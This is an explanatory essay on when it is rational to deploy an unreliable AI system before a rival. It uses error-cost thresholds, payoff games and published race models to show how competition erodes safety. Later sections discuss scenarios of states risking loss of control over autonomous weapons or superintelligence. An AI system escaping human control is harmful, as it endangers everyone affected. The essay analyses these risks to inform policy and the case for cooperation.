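# When It Is Rational to Deploy an Unreliable AI System Before a Rival Does

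## Failure rates, the cost of errors and what a rival changes

Armed forces, intelligence agencies and technology companies sometimes deploy a system knowing roughly how often it will make mistakes. The alternative is usually more testing, which tends to make the system more reliable but takes months or years, during which a rival may deploy one first. The organisation therefore has to weigh the damage its system's errors will do against the damage it expects from coming second. In the US Department of War's AI strategy of 9 January 2026, the secretary told commanders that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*.

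The case for deploying an unreliable AI system before a rival does depends partly on arithmetic. Decision theory, the study of how one party should choose when it is unsure of the outcome, can be used to calculate how much error is worth accepting. Game theory is also needed because the rival is usually making the same calculation. Both start from the known failure rate, which is how often a system errs in a stated task and setting, as measured or estimated before deployment. The rate applies only to that task and setting. A camera system that correctly identifies trucks in 95% of desert images has no known failure rate in snow until someone tries it in snow.

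### Two kinds of error and the rule for acting on an alarm

A system that looks for threats or targets can report one that isn't there (a false positive) or miss one that is (a false negative). These errors rarely do equal harm, and they often harm different people. A targeting system's false positive may harm a bystander, while a false negative lets an enemy fighter go free, and that fighter may later harm soldiers on the side that runs the system. Because of this difference, called error-cost asymmetry, a single accuracy figure is a poor guide to whether a system is good enough to use.

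Suppose an alarm has sounded, and p is the probability that the threat is real. Write C_FP for the cost of a false positive and C_FN for the cost of a false negative. Acting on the alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, since action is a mistake only if the threat is not real. Ignoring the alarm has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is the cheaper course when p × C_FN is larger than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to

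p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, worked out the probability threshold for computer programs that sort cases into classes. The simple form used here assumes that correct decisions cause no loss. If the two errors are equally bad, one should act on any alarm that is more likely real than not. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops to 1%, and it makes sense to act on alarms that are almost certainly false. If a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 90%.

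The rule needs a value for p, and people tend to get p badly wrong when the base rate, the share of real threats or targets among everything a system examines, is low. Suppose a system examines 10,000 objects, one of which is a real threat. It detects 99% of real threats and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless objects. The real threat produces 0.99 alarms on average, and the 9,999 harmless objects produce about 100. The probability that any given alarm is real is therefore about 1%, even though the system classifies 99% of objects correctly.

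Catching more of the real threats would hardly help. Even if the system caught all of them, only about 1% of its alarms would be real. For even half of the alarms to be real, the system could raise a false alarm on no more than about one harmless object in 10,000, a hundredfold improvement. Axelsson (1999) made this argument about software that watches computer networks for break-ins, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in its performance.

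A system can be useful even if few of its alarms are real. When p is about 1%, acting on every alarm is still the better course if a miss is more than about 101 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio is plausible for a smoke detector, where a false alarm means a few minutes standing outside, but much less plausible where acting on an alarm means launching missiles or killing someone. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that responding to every signal from network-monitoring software is expensive, while ignoring the signals defeats the purpose of having the software. It proposes policies on how long operators should wait before responding.

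Waiting is useful if it brings in new evidence. In the example above, if a second sensor with the same error rates makes errors independently of the first and also raises the alarm, the probability of a real threat rises from 1% to about 50%. Independence is hard to achieve, because sensors that share a design or look at the same scene tend to make the same mistakes. There may also not be enough time to wait for more evidence.

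### Deploying now against testing longer

The alarm rule applies to a system already in use. Deciding whether to deploy one at its present failure rate means comparing deploying now with deploying later.

Waiting can do harm even when there is no rival. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* reports Nidhi Kalra and David Groves's finding that introducing self-driving cars when they are just better than human drivers, instead of nearly perfect, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. Human drivers keep crashing while engineers test, so a flawed car can be an improvement. The argument is weak where the existing method works tolerably well or where doing nothing is harmless.

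If the organisation waits to deploy, a rival may go first, and R is the expected loss if the rival does. In this invented example, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, a system that works gains the organisation 10 and one that fails loses it 40. The failure rate is 15% today and will be 3% after more testing.

Deploy now: 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 40 = 2.5

Wait: 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 40 − R = 8.5 − R

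With no rival, R is zero. Deploying now still has some value, but waiting is clearly better because testing makes the system more valuable. Deploying now becomes the better choice only if R exceeds 6.

R is the probability that the rival goes first during the wait, multiplied by the loss if it does. If the loss is 20, R exceeds 6 only when that probability is above 30%. If the loss is 60, a probability above 10% is enough. An organisation that overestimates how close its rival is will therefore deploy too early by its own standards, even if it measured its own system carefully. A rival that won't be ready until the testing is over adds nothing to R, and neither does one so far ahead that even early deployment would come too late.

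The same calculation can be used to find how high today's failure rate, f, can be before waiting becomes the better choice. Deploying now is worth 10 − 50f, which is at least as good as waiting when f is no higher than (1.5 + R)/50. This limit is the tolerated failure rate, and each extra unit of R raises it by two percentage points.

The formula assumes that deploying the system prevents the rival's gain whether or not the system works. This leads to an absurd result when R is large. At R = 48.5 the tolerated failure rate reaches 100%, which implies that the organisation should deploy a system that is certain to fail. The assumption is occasionally realistic, for instance if the rival gives up on seeing the deployment and never learns of the failure. More often, a broken system doesn't stop the rival. The organisation then suffers the losses from both the failure and the rival, and the tolerated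 failure rate becomes (1.5 + R)/(50 + R).

| Expected loss from the rival (R) | Tolerated failure rate if any deployment forestalls the rival | Tolerated failure rate if only a working system does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3% |
| 6 | 15% | 13% |
| 20 | 43% | 31% |

On the stricter assumption, R has to exceed about 7.1, rather than 6, before a system with a 15% failure rate is worth deploying early. The gap between the two columns widens as the stakes rise, so an organisation that greatly fears its rival has the most to lose by treating any system it has as one that works.

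When R is high, an organisation can knowingly choose to deploy even though it expects to lose by doing so. Under the simpler formula, deploying now has a negative expected value once the failure rate passes 20%. With R at 20, deploying is still the better choice at any failure rate up to 43%, because waiting has an expected value of −11.5. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls a range of this kind a "suicide region", in a model where both sides share the disaster.

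### When the rival is deciding too

A rival watches its competitors, and its decision depends on what it expects them to do. So far R has been a fixed number, which leaves out this response. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, treats competition in much the same way. It subtracts a fixed cost of delay from the value of waiting, which lowers the threshold for committing early, and it leaves the interaction between competitors for later work.

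In the simplest model of this, each of two sides either deploys early or waits. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, used it for two countries deciding whether to build new weapons. Deploying early lowers a side's payoff by c. Deploying while the other side waits adds g, and waiting while the other side deploys subtracts l. If both wait, each gets zero. The table below shows the payoffs to the side that chooses the row, and the other side faces the same table.

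| | Rival deploys early | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Deploy early** | −c | g − c |
| **Wait** | −l | 0 |

In the worked example, c was 6 because deploying early yielded 2.5 instead of 8.5. That example included only the loss from being left behind, l, and ignored any gain from leading, g. When both are included and the rival deploys early with probability q, deploying early is the better choice if c is less than (1 − q) × g + q × l.

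If its rival waits, each side does better by deploying early when g exceeds c; if its rival deploys early, the condition is that l exceeds c. These two comparisons give four possible cases.

If g and l both exceed c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by deploying early, whatever the other does. Both therefore deploy early and end up with −c, though both would have preferred zero. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, gives the example of a defence minister negotiating limits on autonomous strike drones. Each side's best outcome is to accelerate while the other keeps to the limits, so the two are heading for an arms race that neither wants. Without enforcement, a promise to wait does little to prevent this, because each side gains by breaking it.

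If l exceeds c but g does not, the game is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who will all eat well if everyone stays at his post, but any of whom may run off after a rabbit. Each side wants to do whatever the other does. Both waiting and both deploying early are stable outcomes, because neither side would gain by changing course alone. Both sides would prefer that they both wait, but each may deploy early because it doubts that the other will wait. With c at 6, g at 2 and l at 20, deploying early becomes the better choice once the probability that the rival will do so passes 22%, so a side may sensibly go first even if it thinks its rival will very likely wait.

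If only g exceeds c, the game is chicken. Each side would like to deploy early while the other waits, but does better to wait if it sees the other going ahead. In the stable outcomes, one side deploys early and the other waits. The danger is that both deploy early, each expecting the other to give way. The game rewards whichever side can commit first and visibly, which is a bad incentive when the system still needs testing.

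If neither g nor l exceeds c, waiting is best whatever the rival does. An organisation that hurries anyway has misjudged one of the three quantities or is hurrying for some other reason.

Whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends only on g and c. Fear of being left behind raises l, but no value of l can make early deployment the best reply to a rival who is waiting. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay about the race to build AI far beyond human ability, reaches the same result in a model where the danger comes from the technology itself. In that model, how bad it would be to lose does not affect which of the two games the sides are in.

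This point is easy to miss. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) reprints part of a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, before Russia did. The memorandum covers the cases in which Britain builds alone, Russia builds alone, and both build. It argues that if both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off, but if only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off, so building was the better choice. Jervis notes that the memorandum leaves out the case in which neither country builds. In the table's terms, it establishes that l exceeds c but gives no value for mutual restraint.

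Jervis nonetheless regarded the loss from being left behind, l, as the strongest force driving such rivalries. When l is small, a state does not have to guess what its rival will do, because it can wait and respond. The American argument over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb was about the size of this loss. Opponents believed that the country's margin of safety was wide enough to absorb a Soviet lead, while advocates believed that a Soviet lead made catastrophe "all but certain". The two camps could have agreed on every technical estimate of the bomb and still disagreed about the programme, because they disagreed about l. Between states, l also depends on enmity, which is how bad a rival's victory would be on a scale where a shared disaster counts as 1.

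The gain from leading is just as open to dispute. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) list the usual sources of first-mover advantage, the gain from deploying before a rival: patents and secrecy, customers who find it hard to switch, and early access to scarce hardware, data and researchers. They also note that this advantage may not exist, because a company that enters later can free-ride on the leader's research, knows more about the market and faces less regulatory uncertainty. Some studies find that these benefits often outweigh those of going first. In those cases, g is small or negative and the prisoner's dilemma disappears.

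Baliga and Sjöström show that two sides can end up racing even when both would rather wait. In their model, each side knows its own cost of arming but not the other's. As an invented example, suppose each side's cost of deploying early, c, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, the gain from leading, g, is 0.5, and the loss from being left behind, l, is 20. Only a side with a cost below 0.5 would deploy early against a rival sure to wait, so 5% of possible rivals would do so. That 5% risk of being left behind makes early deployment the better choice for any side with a cost below about 1.5. About 15% of possible rivals will now deploy early, which makes it the better choice for sides with costs up to about 3.4. Repeating the reasoning raises the threshold to about 7.1, and then past 10, where it includes every side. Both sides therefore deploy early, even though there was about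 a 90% chance that neither would have done so against a rival sure to wait.

The chain stops early if low-cost rivals are rare enough, or if one side's costs are common knowledge. Baliga and Sjöström also find that talking can prevent the race almost entirely when sides that would arm regardless are rare enough, even though promises are unenforceable. Talking has no such effect in a prisoner's dilemma. It therefore matters in practice which game the rivals are in, which is also why people who favour or oppose haste argue about the label.

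Researchers disagree about which game describes the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could stand in for human thinking at most tasks. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) multiply the amount that haste adds to a country's chance of winning by the gap between first and second prize. If the product exceeds the harm that a hasty winner does to both countries, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, mutual caution is stable as well as mutual haste. Katzke and Futerman (2024) see a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects to the prisoner's dilemma because the gains from racing may be smaller than its advocates think, and because one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. The second objection challenges the model itself, since the payoff table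 assumes that neither side's choice affects the other's.

The table also assumes that two sides who both deploy early are worse off than two who both wait, which need not be true. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two unsafe players earn 2 each per round and two safe players earn 1 each. Game theorists call this a deadlock, because both players prefer the unsafe outcome to the safe one. It becomes a dilemma only when a player's accumulated risk of ruin from unsafe play can exceed about 13%. Anyone who calls a rivalry a race to the bottom, in which each side cuts safety because the other might and both end up worse off, is assuming that the risks have passed a similar threshold.

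### What the arithmetic leaves out

In the worked example, the loss of 40 from a failure falls on the organisation making the choice. Other people may lose more. Askell and her co-authors give the example of a 2018 recall of over 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles with a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' buyers. They expect companies to spend too little on preventing harm to people who are not their customers. Suppose outsiders lose a further 100 from each failure. Deploying now is then worth −12.5 and waiting is worth 5.5 − R, so early deployment is justified only if R exceeds 18. An organisation that counts only its own losses will deploy at any R above 6. Ignoring outsiders can also bias the choice towards waiting. If a rival's lead would hurt allies or citizens who have no say in the decision, an R that reflects only the organisation's interests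 is too low.

Use also teaches a company things that testing does not, which is a real argument for deploying early. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* distinguishes lessons that require full production, which favour deployment, from those a limited trial can provide, which favour going in stages. Production experience is worth less than it seems if it applies only to a fragile design that the company will soon replace. A well-planned trial may provide much of the learning with far less exposure, so companies seldom have to choose between full deployment and waiting. Learning from use also depends on someone discovering the errors. If nobody investigates whether a target was the right one, a false positive is recorded as a success.

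Whether the organisation can undo the deployment matters at least as much. If it could withdraw the system at the first sign of trouble and limit the cost of a failure to 10 instead of 40, deploying now would be worth 7 and waiting 9.4 − R, so R would only have to exceed 2.4 to justify deploying now. A company that runs software on its own servers can sometimes do this, but an army can't undo the harm if its system kills the wrong person. If an early deployment prompts the rival to deploy, that may also be impossible to reverse, even if the system itself is easy to switch off. Economists have long held that waiting has value when an investment is irreversible and its results are uncertain. Rivalry usually reduces that value, but not always. Tan cites a 2002 model by Weeds in which both competitors hold back if the uncertainty is large enough.

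The failure rate is also uncertain, although the calculations treat it as known. An organisation that sees three failures in 20 trials has measured a rate of 15%, but those results are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to about 38%. At the low end, even a slight threat from a rival would justify early deployment, while at the high end only a severe threat would. The trials may also have been easier than real use. An enemy who works out how a system fails will try to make it fail more often, and testers on a range cannot fully anticipate that.

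For a single decision that nobody can revise, only the average failure rate matters. Deploying now is worth 2.5 whether the rate is known to be 15% or is equally likely to be 5% or 25%. The two cases differ in the value of further testing. The system is worth 7.5 at a 5% failure rate and −2.5 at 25%, so a quick test that revealed the true rate would let the organisation deploy the system at 5% and shelve it at 25%, for an average value of 3.75. Even if the test did nothing to improve the system, it would be worthwhile as long as the delay added less than 1.25 to the expected loss from the rival.

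## A model of two states racing to use a technology neither has mastered

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing to use a powerful technology, such as autonomous drone swarms or a new cyberweapon, that could cause a disaster for both of them. Unlike a simple choice between deploying early and waiting, the model allows a state to field a weaker version that it understands better, an option armed forces often have. It also includes progress during the wait, when a rival that is behind may catch up. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, lists the work among its publications, and the manuscript is marked as preliminary.

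Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and can see the other's level. In every period, both states simultaneously choose whether to deploy the technology and how strong a version to use. A state at level 1 can wait or deploy the one version it has. A state at level 2 can wait, deploy a weaker version, or deploy the strongest version it knows how to build. If the period ends without a winner or a disaster, each state has a fixed chance, α, of moving up a level before the next period.

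A deployment can win the race, fail harmlessly or cause a disaster that ruins both sides. The chance of disaster depends on how close the version is to the limit of the state's knowledge. It is δ₀ for the strongest version the state can build and a smaller δ₁ for a version one step weaker. The chance of a harmless failure, σ, is higher for weaker versions. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and runs neither risk, which is the reason to wait. If both states deploy, the one with the stronger version acts first, and the other gets a turn only if that attempt fails harmlessly. A coin toss decides who acts first if the versions are equally strong.

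A disaster gives both states a payoff of −1. Otherwise the winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is enmity. Stafford and his co-authors keep e below 1, so each state would always rather lose than suffer the disaster. Within that range, people can disagree widely about the value of e for a given rival. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) quotes the physicist Arthur Compton on the fear that the first atomic test would destroy the Earth's atmosphere. Compton thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run that risk, which puts e well below 1 even for a Nazi victory.

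### When a state that is behind will gamble

A one-shot simplification, cruder than the model itself, shows why a laggard might deploy something dangerous. Suppose it will lose for certain if it waits, and it has a single chance to deploy. Waiting is worth −e. Deploying causes a disaster with probability δ and fails harmlessly with probability σ, in which case the laggard loses anyway. Its expected payoff is −δ − σe, which is better than −e when

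δ < e(1 − σ)

If σ is 0.5, the laggard will accept a disaster risk of up to 15% when enmity is 0.3, and up to 30% when enmity is 0.6. It will also accept more risk if the weapon is more likely to work. If σ falls to 0.2, the limit at enmity 0.3 rises from 15% to 24%.

The laggard can gain far less from gambling than the leader loses. At enmity 0.3 and a disaster risk of 14%, gambling improves the laggard's expected payoff from −0.30 to −0.29. The leader would otherwise have won with a payoff of 0, but its expected payoff falls to about −0.25.

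Waiting offers the laggard more hope in the full model than in the one-shot calculation because it may catch up, but waiting is also less safe because the leader may cause a disaster in the meantime. These differences largely offset each other in Stafford and colleagues' main example, which sets enmity at 0.3, the weaker version's disaster risk at 5%, and the chance of moving up a level at 25% per period. The version available at level 1 fails harmlessly half the time, and the strongest version available at level 2 does so 5% of the time. The laggard gambles if the disaster risk of its strongest version is below about 17%, close to the 15% threshold in the one-shot calculation.

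### How safer technology can raise the total risk

Above 17%, the laggard holds back and the leader becomes more careful too. Their behavior changes again at about 20%. The table shows what the states do on either side of these two points. The totals come from applying the model's rules, with the values above, to a race that begins with one state at level 2 and the other at level 1.

| Disaster risk of the strongest version | What the states do | Total chance of a disaster |
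|---|---|---|
| 16% | Both deploy their strongest versions at once | about 17% |
| 19% | The leader deploys its weaker version and the laggard waits; if the laggard catches up, both deploy their strongest | about 10% |
| 22% | Both wait; if the laggard catches up, both deploy the weaker version | about 4% |

Suppose that researchers make the strongest version safer, cutting its disaster risk from 22% to 16%. The total chance of a disaster rises from about 4% to about 17%, because both states now use a version they had avoided. This is risk compensation, taking more risk because the technology has become safer. Further improvements reduce the total, since the states have no more dangerous version to switch to, but the strongest version must become much safer before the total returns to about 4%. If its disaster risk falls to 6%, the total is still above 6%.

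Part of the increase comes from the leader's reaction to the laggard. At a risk of 16%, the leader would prefer its weaker version if the laggard were going to wait. It uses its strongest version instead because that gives it a good chance of ending the race before the laggard's attempt can go wrong. Above 20%, the leader has more reason to wait for mastery, because it expects both sides to be careful if the laggard catches up, so losing its lead would do it less harm.

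The outcome is different between bitter enemies. At enmity 0.6, the laggard gambles whenever the disaster risk is below a threshold of just over 30%, so both states already deploy their strongest versions when that risk is 22%, and the total risk is about 24%. Cutting the disaster risk to 16% lowers the total to about 17%. Safety research therefore helps most when states are already using the dangerous version, and can do harm when they are holding back from using it.

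Stafford and colleagues apply this to fully autonomous weapons, which they say major militaries are holding back from because the weapons might make mistakes. A partial improvement might persuade governments that such weapons are safe enough while substantial risks remain. They suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share safety results until the improvement is large, or work on making a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead. To apply this advice well, researchers need to know what states would otherwise do, because withholding a safety improvement from a government that is about to deploy anyway leaves its weapon more dangerous.

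All these totals assume that the states settle on the least dangerous stable outcome. More than one outcome can be stable for the same values, and states that distrust each other may end up in a more dangerous one. In the model, this matters most when the incentive to cut corners is moderate, because each state will then hold back only if it expects the other to do so.

### Close races and capable laggards

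In the model, the laggard waits if enmity is moderate or its technology hardly works. The race then becomes more dangerous when the laggard catches up, because both states begin to deploy. If enmity is high and the laggard's technology has a reasonable chance of winning, the race is more dangerous while the laggard is behind.

Stafford and colleagues illustrate this with a disaster risk of 11% for a state's strongest version and 1% for the weaker one. Knowledge grows slowly, at 1% per period, and even the strongest version available at level 2 fails harmlessly 75% of the time. Suppose that enmity is 0.9 and that the less powerful version fails harmlessly 86% of the time. A state that is behind will gamble on the less powerful version at a risk of 11% per attempt. If it catches up, it can build something equally powerful at a risk of 1%, and prefers to. The total chance of a disaster is about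 41% while one state is behind and about 7% once they are level. These totals are much higher than the risk of one attempt because most attempts fail harmlessly and the states try again.

With the same values, if enmity is below about 0.14, neither state deploys until it has mastered the technology, and the risk is zero. Lowering enmity never raises the total risk in this model, but improving safety or closing the gap between the rivals can.

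These results suggest that a third country could make a race between bitter rivals safer either by helping the laggard catch up or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Either could go badly wrong. Helping a laggard that is far behind may make it just capable enough to gamble, and outsiders would have to judge the gap accurately to know whether their help would have that effect. Stafford and his co-authors think it may be better to reduce enmity or to dissuade both sides from deploying.

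The paper's main results still hold if a disaster harms only the state that caused it, if a third state joins, or if even the highest knowledge level remains risky. The paper does not work out what happens when states can choose how much to spend on research, or when the race ends because one side gets far enough ahead. In the second case, corner-cutting is expected to peak around when the state that is behind is about to give up.

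### Whether it helps to know how far the rival has got

In the model above, each state knows exactly how advanced its rival is. Real states spend heavily to learn how advanced their rivals are and to hide their own progress, and theorists disagree about whether better knowledge makes a race safer.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner succeeds with probability s, and otherwise there is a disaster. If µ is small, teams differ little in capability, so a team can win by choosing a low level of safety. Enmity has the same meaning as before, except that it can be as high as 1.

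In the model, teams may know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. For two teams with µ at 2 and enmity at 1, the risk of disaster is zero if teams know nobody's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if all capabilities are public. A weak team that knows only its own capability takes large risks, but weak teams seldom win. When capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety whenever the runner-up is close behind, regardless of how capable both teams are.

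When enmity is low and skill counts for little, private knowledge is riskier than public knowledge, an exception to the rule that public knowledge is worst. With µ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 42% when capabilities are public and 56% when they are private. Ignorance is still safest, with zero risk, but this is of limited practical use because a state can hardly avoid learning something about its own programme.

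Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of this set-up but add luck. The better performer is more likely to win but not certain to, and a number m, which they call decisiveness, sets how much a lead raises the chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 in performance gives a 55% chance when m is 2, about 65% when it is 6, and about 88% when it is 20. As m grows without limit, their model becomes that of Armstrong and his co-authors.

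Public information has two opposite effects. States that learn the gap between them is wide compete less, while states that learn it is narrow cut safety sharply. If luck plays a large part, cutting safety gains a state little even in a close race, so the second effect is weak and public information is safer than private. If small leads are decisive, the second effect can outweigh the first, making private information safer. With µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, the safer option switches at an m of about 6. The disagreement between the papers therefore depends mostly on whether the best performer is sure to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect luck to matter most early in research and least in the final stages, so openness about capabilities may help at first and become dangerous later.

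The paper's historical example of dangerous secrecy is the race for intercontinental missiles. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his country's factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to catch up. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The episode is good evidence that a mistaken belief about a rival can speed up an arms programme. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the paper doesn't measure how carefully the Americans built and handled the missiles. The paper also gives only one case for each combination of public or private information with a large or small gap, so the cases illustrate the theory but hardly test it.

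Information can also help rivals sustain restraint if they can respond to each other over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance, and they risk a shared disaster whenever the leading system gets ahead of safety research. They race if the danger is low. If it is high, only holding the pace down is stable, and in between either can happen. Hiding capabilities makes restraint harder to sustain, according to the summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). A firm can't make its restraint depend on a rival's progress if it can't see that progress.

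### Short races, long races and the income along the way

The length of a race also affects how much risk the competitors take. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) simulate a population of AI developers who imitate whichever strategies earn most. A developer who ignores safety throughout moves s times as fast as a careful one but, with probability p, suffers a setback that wipes out its winnings.

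In a short race, the final prize is worth far more than any income earned on the way. If two rivals both ignore safety, they reach the prize s times sooner but each keeps its share only with probability 1 − p. They would both do better by being careful if s(1 − p) is less than 1, or

p > 1 − 1/s

Individual developers need a much larger risk to deter them. Against a careful rival, a careful developer gets half the prize, and against a reckless one it gets nothing. A reckless developer gets the whole prize in the first case and half in the second, s times sooner, if it escapes a setback. If the two kinds of rival are equally likely, being careful pays only when 3s(1 − p) is less than 1, or

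p > 1 − 1/(3s)

For developers who move 1.5 times as fast by ignoring safety, the two thresholds are setback probabilities of about 33% and 78%. Developers race to the bottom on safety between these thresholds. Above 78%, fear of a setback makes them careful. Below 33%, they are better off if they all hurry, and Han and colleagues warn that regulation could do harm. But their measure of welfare averages only the developers' own payoffs, so a setback that also injured customers or bystanders would justify caution at a probability below 33%.

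In a long race, the prize is remote and most of the value comes from income along the way. Careful strategies then tend to dominate, partly because a developer caught cutting corners loses that round's income. Developers in the simulation can even be too cautious, staying safe when the risk is low enough that all of them would gain from moving faster. If more teams enter a short race, caution fails under a wider range of conditions, because a single reckless team can beat the rest.

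Abraham and colleagues find something similar about income when they extend their model of the race to AGI beyond a single decision. Countries choose a pace and keep to it through many rounds, with AGI failing to arrive in any given round with probability p. Each round without AGI brings some income from lesser advances. Write D for the amount by which the gain from hurrying exceeds the shared harm, and I for the extra income per round that a country gets from keeping to the slower pace. Mutual caution is stable if

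I > D(1 − p)/p

Suppose, for illustration, that D is 6. If AGI has an even chance of arriving in each round, caution has to bring in more than 6 extra per round to be stable. If the chance is only 10%, it has to bring in more than about 0.7. Countries that think AGI is imminent therefore have much less reason to be patient, whether or not they are right. The formula also requires the slower pace to be more profitable until AGI arrives, which may not be true if customers prefer the newest product.

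If countries can change pace in response to each other, the threat of permanent retaliation can also keep them cautious. For this to work, each country needs some way to verify whether the other has sped up.

### A 10% chance of losing control against a 99% chance of losing a war

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) describes how a government might persuade itself to take an extreme gamble. Military leaders might estimate that giving weapons more autonomy creates a 10% chance of losing control over them, possibly ending in human extinction, while holding back means a 99% chance of losing a war. Hendrycks and colleagues think rational leaders may take the 10% risk. The paper uses these illustrative figures to argue for cooperation.

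Whether the gamble is rational depends on three things besides the two percentages. The first is enmity, e, which is how bad defeat is compared with extinction. If extinction counts as a loss of 1 and developing the weapons guarantees victory as long as control holds, developing them has an expected loss of 0.1 and holding back has an expected loss of 0.99e. The gamble is then worthwhile whenever e is above about 0.1, so leaders who regard defeat as even a fifth as bad as extinction would take it. People in neutral countries, who have no say in the decision, would suffer the extinction but perhaps not the defeat, so their e could be close to zero.

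It is also generous to assume that the weapons guarantee victory. If the state would still lose the war half the time after developing them, enmity has to exceed about 0.19 for the gamble to be worthwhile. If it would lose 90% of the time, enmity has to exceed about 0.56. If it would lose 99% of the time anyway, no enmity below 1 is enough. A rival that responds by developing the same weapons could easily push the chance of defeat back up, so leaders should compare the 99% chance of defeat without the weapons with the chance of defeat after the rival has reacted.

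The rival's weapons may also go out of control. If the rival would deploy equally dangerous systems whatever this state does, holding back does not remove the 10% risk. Tan uses this reasoning to find that the harm from a catastrophe does not affect the decision when all players suffer it equally, so even a larger catastrophe would deter no one. The result depends on the danger being the same no matter who deploys or how quickly. Suppose instead that the rival alone would run a 10% risk, while two hurried projects would each run a 20% risk, or 36% together if the risks are independent. With an even chance of winning the war, racing would be worthwhile only if enmity were above about 0.46.

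Katzke and Futerman accept that a state concerned only with its own survival might take such a gamble. In their example, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at nearly all tasks. If it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will develop the technology, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. The United States counts both outcomes as equally bad, so it goes ahead. But Katzke and Futerman argue that the beliefs that lead a state to race also make racing self-defeating.

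A state will think a race necessary only if it believes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that its rivals understand this. Those rivals would then see the state's project as a threat to their existence and might attack it before it succeeded, or steal its results and keep pace if they could spy on it. The project's AI would also have to improve very quickly to overtake every other military and AI system, and AI is hardest to control when its capabilities jump. Whoever ran the project would hold decisive power at home as well, which could destroy the liberal democracy that the race was meant to defend.

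Even a modest risk of war supports the reply. In the example, an 11% chance that the project provokes a catastrophic war would raise the risk of going ahead from 10% to 20%, which removes the case for it. The case also weakens if Chinese dominance is less bad than extinction. If a Chinese project had the same 10% chance of losing control, the United States would need enmity above about 0.44 to prefer going ahead.

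However, treating defeat as less bad than extinction does not always favour restraint. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which includes a model with the same simplification, notes that a more realistic value for defeat could make racing more tempting, particularly if the chance of catastrophe is low. If defeat is tolerable, a state has less to fear from holding back alone, but a state considering whether to break an agreement also has less to fear from the race that would follow.

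The reply also leaves a state with a difficult choice if its rival is already racing, since racing is then the best response even in a stag hunt. Katzke and Futerman are hopeful that an agreement could be verified, because a superintelligence project would need so much energy, hardware and staff that it would be hard to hide. Their argument therefore gives a state strong reason to seek an agreement but much less reason to stop alone. It is less persuasive to someone who expects AI to bring gradual military gains, although that person also has less reason to hurry.

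### The numbers that the models take as given

None of these models measures the quantities its answer depends on. Stafford and his co-authors find large changes in behaviour at disaster risks of 17% and 20%, but no state could estimate such a risk to within three percentage points before using the technology. Estimates tend to come from opinion because a shared catastrophe, unlike a harmless failure, can't be observed in repeated trials. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models a frontrunner and a laggard deciding whether to pause, estimates the chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI at 15%. It bases this figure on surveys, including one of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38% and 51% gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance. The figure is a fair summary of what researchers believe, but it is not a known failure rate.

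The value of coming first is equally uncertain, and most of the models assume a large prize. Lohn (2026), in *Rock, Paper, Scissors, ... Dynamite*, analyzes a version of the children's game in which only one player gets a new move, dynamite, that beats both rock and paper but loses to scissors. The opponent plays scissors more often, the player with dynamite responds by playing rock more often, and that player's chance of winning rises only from 50% to about 56%. The advantage is usually even smaller when the game has more than three moves. This shows that an impressive new capability may bring only a small advantage once the opponent has adapted, although such a game can't show how much an AI weapon would be worth. In the race models, a small advantage would mean a low value of e and much less reason to gamble.

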